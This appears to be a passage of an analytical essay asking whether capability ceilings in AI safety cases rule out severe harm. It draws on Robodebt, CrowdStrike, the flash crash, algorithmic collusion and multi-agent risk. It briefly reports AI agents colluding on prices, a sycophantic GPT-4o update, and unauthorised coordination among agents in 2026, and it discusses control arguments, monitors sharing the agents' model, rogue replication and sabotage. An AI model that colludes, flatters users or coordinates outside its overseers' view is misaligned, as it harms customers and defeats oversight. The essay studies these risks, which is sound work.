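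The missing skills may also become easier to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum is most concerned about design tools being used by AI agents, which can plan work and run the software themselves. Teran (2026) writes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that agents that write and debug code have opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. An expert interviewed for NTI's edition of the scan noted that more companies now offer biological design through a web page. A general agent below the ceiling could therefore use a narrow tool that is also below it, and connecting them would change neither score.

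Laboratory work remains an obstacle. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes the risk to the combination of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing. It considers easier access to knowledge the most immediate danger, and AI-assisted design of pathogens the most serious in the long term. On present evidence, no narrow scientific model has caused severe harm, so these models aren't counterexamples to the universal claim. They still show that low risk can't be inferred from a low general score, because the score would have been just as low if the danger had been real.

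### Unreliable systems with authority

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed a very large number of people with software far simpler than any language model. The government used it from 2015 to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

The method treated a person's yearly income as if it were earned evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Spread over all 26 fortnights, their income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Although the arithmetic is correct, this conclusion is false, and it would be false for almost anyone with irregular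 work. Many people who claim benefits work irregularly.

The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Counts of everyone affected are higher. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports that about 450,000 people joined the class action, and the Prime Minister of Australia has referred to more than 500,000 victims. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links the scheme to suicides. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by the Attorney-General's Department).

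Whether this was severe harm in the sense used by safety cases depends on how the harm is counted. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, which is well over US$1 billion. But A$1.76 billion of that was debts the government gave up, many of which it should never have claimed. The money it actually took from people was worth roughly US$500 million. The damage also built up over about four years rather than in a single incident. A definition that counts only single incidents would exclude Robodebt, which seems to me a reason to distrust the definition.

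No ceiling could have excluded the software, because a system that can only divide by 26 is at the bottom of any scale. In the notation of the general claim, r(h) is zero for this hazard, and no ceiling can be lower than that. It is largely true that officials caused the harm and the software only did what they told it to. They ignored warnings about whether the scheme was legal, and they kept it going for three years after heavy public criticism in 2016. But a safety case that covers every route to harm has to cover people who trust a bad system too much, as these officials did.

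The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved something closer to AI. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded back everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, and that officials got no explanation of why it had picked a case.

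Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The country's data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Compensation has cost billions of euros, so this case passes the financial threshold more clearly than Robodebt.

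It is hard to say how much of the damage the model caused. The rule that a family lost its whole benefit over a small mistake came from the law and the way officials interpreted it, and many families came under suspicion by other means. The model only selected which families officials would check for mistakes, and it did this narrow task badly.

### Why a ceiling can point the wrong way

A weaker model can do more harm through its mistakes. Suppose an agency makes 500,000 decisions a year. A model that gets 10% of them wrong would harm 50,000 people, and one that gets 1% wrong would harm 5,000. If the agency won't accept more than 10,000 wrong decisions a year, it needs a model with at least enough capability to keep the error rate at 2% or lower.

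A minimum capability level can conflict with a maximum. If only models above level 6 are accurate enough for the agency, and models above level 5 can break into well-defended networks, no level of general capability is safe on both counts. The agency would have to change how it deploys the model. For example, if staff caught 80% of the mistakes, a model with a 5% error rate would leave only 1% of decisions wrong, so a weaker model might be accurate enough.

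More capable models don't always reduce total harm either, since people give more authority to systems that work well. An agency might test a model that is wrong 10% of the time on 100,000 cases, resulting in 10,000 errors. If the next model is wrong only 1% of the time, the agency might let it handle all 5 million cases, resulting in 50,000 errors. Staff may also check the better model less carefully.

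It also matters whether a model stops when it is out of its depth. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

In autumn 2026 the rate varied widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, although it ranked second on the firm's index of general capability.

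The rate doesn't account for how many questions a model answers correctly, and a model that answers nearly all of them correctly has few chances to guess. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. We can use these figures to work out how often each model answers wrongly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
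|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the most knowledge of these four models and Argon has the least, but Fable gives wrong answers about six times as often as Argon. An agency that passed unanswered questions to its staff might well be safer with Argon, though its staff would have much more work. An agency without staff to take those questions might prefer Fable.

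Even a tiny model can do well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, so it answers at most 8% of all the questions wrongly. That is a smaller share than Fable 5.2's, though LFM3-1.7B presumably answers far fewer questions correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found the same lack of connection in an earlier set of models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer questions correctly but had a lower hallucination rate.

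The rate of this kind of error doesn't rise or fall steadily with new releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher on the capability index. It also rose between Argon and Carbon, which scored nine points higher. The rate also depends on settings. Carbon's is 4% at medium effort instead of 11%. So a limit on general capability wouldn't reliably make this kind of error more or less common.

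Answering these questions of fact is different from deciding whether somebody owes the government money. An agency would have to measure errors on its own cases, count how many its staff catch, and check whether the same people keep getting wrong decisions. That last check would have exposed the flaw in income averaging very early, because its errors affected people with irregular earnings.

### Chatbots with very many users

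A chatbot can affect someone emotionally even if it has very little general capability. ELIZA, a program from 1966, mostly picked out keywords and turned people's statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In 2023 Belgian newspapers reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that was far behind the best models of the time. His widow blamed the chatbot. He already had severe anxiety, and nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

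A single death, though tragic, falls below the thresholds for severe harm in safety cases, so the argument for severe harm rests on the number of users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third, though the groups may overlap.

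None of these figures shows that ChatGPT caused anything. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and distress may lead people to turn to a chatbot. To tell whether ChatGPT had an effect, we would need to know how the same people would have fared without it.

Experiments have come closer to showing whether chatbots make people lonelier, but have not settled it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, not how much they used the chatbot, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Everyone in the trial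 had a chatbot, so the trial can't show the effect of having one.

A chatbot can also help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested their therapy chatbot, Therabot, in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Among those who used it for four weeks, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, much more than in a waiting-list group. Staff watched the conversations for signs of crisis, which users of most commercial chatbots can't count on.

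The effect that would matter for a safety case may be too small for any trial to detect. Around 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of a chatbot's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, 720 more people would die, which is severe by most of the definitions in use. A 1% reduction would save the same number. A conventional trial would need about 1.7 billion people in each group to detect a difference of that size. We therefore can't rule out severe harm or a large benefit from chatbots, and the evidence doesn't establish either.

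A capability ceiling would do little to settle the matter. A company can offer a weak model to as many people as a strong one, and more cheaply. A stronger model may be better both at recognising a crisis and at keeping a lonely person talking. How the developer trains the model to treat people probably matters more than either ability. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The update changed how the model treated people much more than what it could do, so a capability index would have been a poor way to detect the problem.

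### What a ceiling still bounds

Despite these cases, an advocate can still defend the narrower claim that a general-purpose model below the ceiling can't cause severe harm through sustained, skilled action of its own. This claim must assume that the model has only the affordances its developer specified, and that no expert or specialised tool supplies the skills it lacks.

Rogue replication fits this description well, because skill in chemistry can't make up for poor planning in a model that has to survive for months. Covert sabotage of a company that monitors its systems closely also fits if it has to continue for weeks. MegaSyn and software that can only divide an income by 26 will never do either.

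A ceiling on general capability protects less well against misuse. It may limit what a novice can do with only a general chatbot, if the model is too weak to spot and correct the novice's mistakes. It limits more skilled users less, and it hardly limits a trained biologist with a good design tool. For cyberattacks, it limits only operations that nobody can split into short, easy tasks.

The narrower claim covers unidentified hazards that require sustained work of this kind, such as a month of deception. But a developer can't tell how many unidentified hazards require such work. Some may need only a bad formula that a government department is willing to use.

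## Many weak systems acting together

Robodebt went wrong because of one bad formula, but a group of systems can fail badly even if each looks harmless on its own. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that two properties make serious accidents almost inevitable in some systems, however carefully people run them. One is interactive complexity, which means that small failures can combine in ways the system's operators can't foresee. The other is tight coupling, which means that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, explains that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

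Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had both problems on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a piece of trading code but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that stopped this code when it had finished, and didn't retest the code. In July 2012 it reused the old code's on-switch for a new program, and a technician failed to copy the new program to one of the eight servers. None of these steps did any harm by itself. When the market opened, customers' orders switched on the old code on the eighth server, and it kept trading because the function that had been moved no longer stopped it.

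While processing 212 small orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new program from the seven servers that were working properly. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers cite Knight as a case of severe harm, though the loss was less than half their own threshold of $1 billion.

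Some safety researchers consider Perrow too pessimistic. Air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews run complex, tightly coupled systems for years without a disaster. Knight's case partly supports these critics, because an automatic limit on the firm's positions would have stopped the trading early. But both sides attribute accidents to how people design and run the whole system, which a capability test of one component doesn't measure.

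Groups of weak systems can cause serious harm in at least three ways. A failure can spread from one system to the next, many copies can make the same mistake at once, or many small changes can add up to harm that no single system caused.

### How a failure spreads

A simple branching model describes the spread. Suppose each failure triggers R others on average. The first failure leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

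1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

This gives 2 failures at an R of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Above 1, a failure can spread until it runs out of systems to reach, though it may also die out early by luck. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, as is usual for rare, independent events, the chance that it never stops with unlimited systems is about 18% at an R of 1.1 and 80% at an R of 2.

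General capability doesn't appear in the formula, but it can raise or lower R. Suppose each AI agent passes its work to three others, and each of these has a 30% chance of failing if the work is wrong. R is then 0.9 and the expected total is 10. A more capable model might catch more mistakes and cut the 30% to 20%, which would reduce R to 0.6 and the expected total to 2.5. But if this improvement leads its owners to connect each agent to five others, R rises to 1 and the expected total has no limit.

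The average is also a poor guide to the worst case. At an R of 0.99, again with a Poisson distribution, 37% of initial failures trigger no others, yet the standard deviation of the total number of failures is nearly 1,000, ten times the average. An operator could see many small failures end on their own and wrongly conclude that a large one can't happen.

Engineers use this model for blackouts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) applies it to simulated failures on a standard test grid. When the model included the way different types of outage trigger each other, the grid turned out to be closer to the point where cascades no longer die out. This matters for AI because companies mostly test their own systems. Suppose two companies run agents that work together, and each failure triggers an average of 0.6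 failures among the same company's agents and 0.3 among the other's. Each company would find an R of 0.6 in its own tests and expect a single failure to grow to 2.5 in total, but the real figure would be 10. Qi and colleagues warn that the model leaves out the physical causes of an outage, so it needs validation before anyone uses it for prediction. Nobody has yet published a measured R for a large network of AI agents.

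### The flash crash

Financial markets offer a better-documented example, because simple trading programs have interacted there for decades. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account by two US regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and sold them on. This raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster.

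Within 13 minutes the futures had fallen 5.1%, and less than 1% of the day's initial buy orders remained. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that, at the worst point, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion of market value.

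Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. No program malfunctioned, and each was doing roughly what its owner wanted. The harm may not have been severe, since most prices had recovered by 3:08 that afternoon and the exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades. The trillion-dollar figure therefore measures how far the failure spread rather than how much anyone finally lost.

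Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated R for the same futures contracts by treating each price change as an event that can trigger others. Their estimates were about 0.3 between 1998 and 2000, 0.7 to 0.8 from 2007 onwards, and 0.95 at the peak of the flash crash. On the branching formula, one piece of outside news would lead to an average of 1.4 price changes when R is 0.3 and 20 when R is 0.95. Nine days before the crash, prices had fallen by a similar amount after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, but R had stayed at its usual level. This suggests that the measure distinguishes price falls driven by bad news from those driven by earlier price changes.

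*Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reports that Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud found Filimonov and Sornette's estimates of R biased, because Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that the influence of a price change fades quickly when the evidence suggests that it fades slowly. Researchers still disagree about how R has changed over time. Anyone who tried to regulate networks of AI agents by their R would have the same difficulty estimating it, with much less data.

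### The same mistake in every copy

A cascade needs links between systems, but copies of one system can fail together without any contact. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each make a mistake 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 copies will be wrong at once, and the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If instead all the copies get the same input and go wrong on the same 1% of inputs, usually none of them will be wrong, but one time in a hundred all 10,000 will be.

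The average is 100 in both cases, and a developer who tests one copy can't tell which case applies because the error rate is 1% either way. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the mistakes of any two copies raises the standard deviation of the number that are wrong from about 10 to about 100. Shared mistakes also make it less useful to have copies check each other. A majority vote among three independent copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time, while a vote among three identical ones would still be wrong 1% of the time.

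The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a failure of this kind. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates. As CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains, one type of update defined 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed at first because every earlier update of this type accepted anything as the twenty-first input. Then an update required the software to check that input, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

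Several layers of testing had failed to catch the mistake. The test cases all accepted anything in the twenty-first position, just as the early updates did, and the program that validated new updates also assumed there would be 21 inputs. The first few releases worked, which must have looked like good evidence that the design was sound. The checks gave little protection because they relied on the same assumptions as the system they were checking.

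Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of Windows devices, but the outage disrupted hospitals and airlines. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the United Kingdom alone, so the outage passes the financial threshold for severe harm in a single incident. It is a stronger counterexample than Knight or the flash crash to the claim that only capable software can do great damage. CrowdStrike describes the faulty update as configuration data, separate from the AI models in its product, so the update was not itself a program.

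A weak AI model with the same access as the security software could have crashed the same computers. The example is therefore relevant to capability ceilings, even though an advocate of ceilings could rightly point out that nobody proposes using an AI capability test to approve ordinary security software.

Using several companies' models instead of one should help, but perhaps less than we hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of four-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them with different designs. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more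 of the ones they still make.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Something went visibly wrong in those cases, but pricing programs can harm customers while working exactly as their owners hoped. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put simple learning programs in charge of prices in a simulated market, usually with two competing firms. Each program tried different prices, recorded the resulting profit, and gradually came to favour the most profitable ones. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

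The pricing programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, typically gaining 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Each program was little more than a table of 3,375 numbers, one for each combination of the two programs' previous prices and the next price to charge, so it would be far below any capability ceiling.

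The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds in an unchanging market to learn this, so critics doubted it would happen in real shops. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence of it at German petrol stations. In areas with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software.

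Language models weaken the objection about training time because they start with a good deal of knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions were only to seek long-term profit and did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

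In a market with sales of $100 billion a year, prices that are 1% too high cost customers $1 billion a year. This loss passes the financial threshold for severe harm, but only if we count a year of slightly high prices as one incident. The harm also doesn't show up in tests of a single agent, since collusion takes at least two agents.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market in which some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. Every model they tested tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering a better product. One shopping agent that does this causes little harm, but if most do, businesses have a reason to compete on speed instead of quality. Researchers are also building tools to look for such problems. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, tests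 for collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate.

### What tests of single agents miss

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion as one of three kinds of failure. The other two are miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The paper also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including network effects, feedback loops and private information. Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, and Hammond and colleagues argue that this misses errors that are acceptable in one agent but compound in a network. Testing agents in isolation also misses conflicts between agents that faithfully serve different people. For example, an agent that is perfectly aligned with its owner may bargain hard on the owner's behalf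 and help start a damaging dispute.

They present their list as a first step that may be incomplete. It is probably more useful for designing tests than for estimating risk, since it doesn't include the likelihood of each failure. In early 2025 they described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, but the unauthorised coordination among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that this has changed.

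In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about what a group of systems could do on purpose. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example, no single agent could produce a financial report alone. The agent that receives the request asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend, then writes the summary.

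They expect this partly because the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies buy cheaper, specialised ones and connect them. If this is right, the weak models that a ceiling allows are the ones people will combine. A patchwork might also grow without anyone noticing, or improve suddenly when somebody introduces a better way of dividing up the work. The agents could hire people for physical or specialist jobs they can't do.

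The ceiling could apply to the whole group instead, but a group whose members change from day to day is hard to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. This would require seeing the traffic between different companies' agents, and no company can currently see all of it.

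Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments to support this argument. In their example, the first agent has to understand the request and divide the work sensibly, which takes a good deal of general ability, so a ceiling might stop that agent even if it allowed the others. They reply that a patchwork could form without a central organiser if agents find or buy the skills they lack, but this remains a conjecture. Single models have also improved quickly, so general ability may well arrive in one model first. Tomašev and colleagues put the task horizon of most models at under three hours, far below that of today's strongest models. If a single model does get there first, the patchwork would matter less as a forecast, but weak models could still exceed a ceiling together.

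### Changes that no single system causes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that involves no accident, collusion or plan. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments depend on taxes from workers, so they have a reason to keep those workers healthy, educated and fairly content.

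If machines did the work better and more cheaply, this reason would weaken. It would be sensible for a company to replace its staff, and a company that refused might lose customers to competitors. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less need to listen to its citizens. Companies that gained from these changes could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, so each shift would make the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to influence their own future, and possibly with human extinction.

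Small steps make such a change hard to notice. Suppose each new AI system reduces the share of a government department's decisions that people make by 5%. No single change looks dramatic, and each system may be about as safe as the one it replaces. After 14 such systems, the share of decisions made by people is less than half what it was at the start. To notice this, the department would have to compare the current share with the original one instead of with last year's.

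The full scenario requires machines that outperform people in almost every part of society, so it doesn't concern weak systems in the ordinary sense. A capability limit well below that level would prevent the scenario, or at least slow it, if the limit applied to every company. A milder version could still happen through many narrow programs that each do one job better than people without reaching the limit.

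*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This seems a fair criticism, since building better AI takes chip factories, reliable electricity, investors and fairly stable governments, and an upheaval on this scale could disrupt all of them. But an interruption wouldn't necessarily restore the influence people had already lost.

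People might keep their influence by other means, since they would still own companies and vote, and could tax AI profits and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might remain rich for a while, but expect them to control a shrinking part of the economy. No society has ever been able to do without most people's labour, so it is hard to know who is right. Like Robodebt, such a loss of influence would fall outside any definition of severe harm that counts only single incidents.

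### Limits on speed, scale and permissions

A defender of capability ceilings might reply that the surrounding institutions caused most of these harms by giving software too much reach, and that limits on speed, scale and permissions would contain them. The accidents largely support this. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so an automatic stop after one minute might have prevented most of its loss. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released such updates in stages. If the faulty update had been stopped after a first stage covering 1% of the affected devices, it would have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. In the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause was enough to steady the futures price.

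Like a ceiling, such limits are attractive because they can work against failures that nobody has predicted. The exchange didn't need to know about the mutual fund's program for the pause to take effect. Similarly, if each agent passes work to two others instead of three, and each still has a 30% chance of failing, R falls from 0.9 to 0.6 whatever the original mistake was.

But somebody has to put the limits in the right places. The pause in 2010 protected the futures market, which recovered, but it didn't cover the connected markets, where many individual shares and funds kept falling. In about 20 minutes, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of these shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from where they had been shortly before.

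Companies also have to apply the limits. As the SEC points out, a rule in force since July 2011 already required brokers like Knight to block orders that exceeded preset limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't linked it to anything that could stop the trading. People had to watch the software that tracked the firm's positions, and the software fell behind when trading was heavy.

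Such limits also have drawbacks. A security company that releases updates slowly gives attackers more time, and a business that makes its agents wait for approval may lose customers to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people check what agents do before it affects the outside world. This could work for a few large payments, but Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second. People can't review actions at that rate, so either the agents would have to run much more slowly or other programs would have to do the checking.

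Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose several layers of protection, including market rules, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring and regulation. They say this would be robust if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four layers misses one dangerous failure in ten. If their misses are independent, only one failure in 10,000 will get past all four, but if they all miss the same ones, one in ten will. CrowdStrike's tests show how easily layers can miss the same failures, and AI monitors could have this problem if they are built on the same model as the agents they watch.

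Speed limits do little about changes that already take years. Limits on permissions could slow the loss of human influence, for instance by reserving certain decisions for people, but competing companies and governments would be more tempted to relax these limits than any others.

Anyone who gives this reply also gives up the claim that a weak model is safe because it is weak. If limits on deployment prevent the harm, the developer is making a control argument and has to show that the limits will hold. The developer can show this for its own agents, but R also depends on the systems that other companies connect to them.
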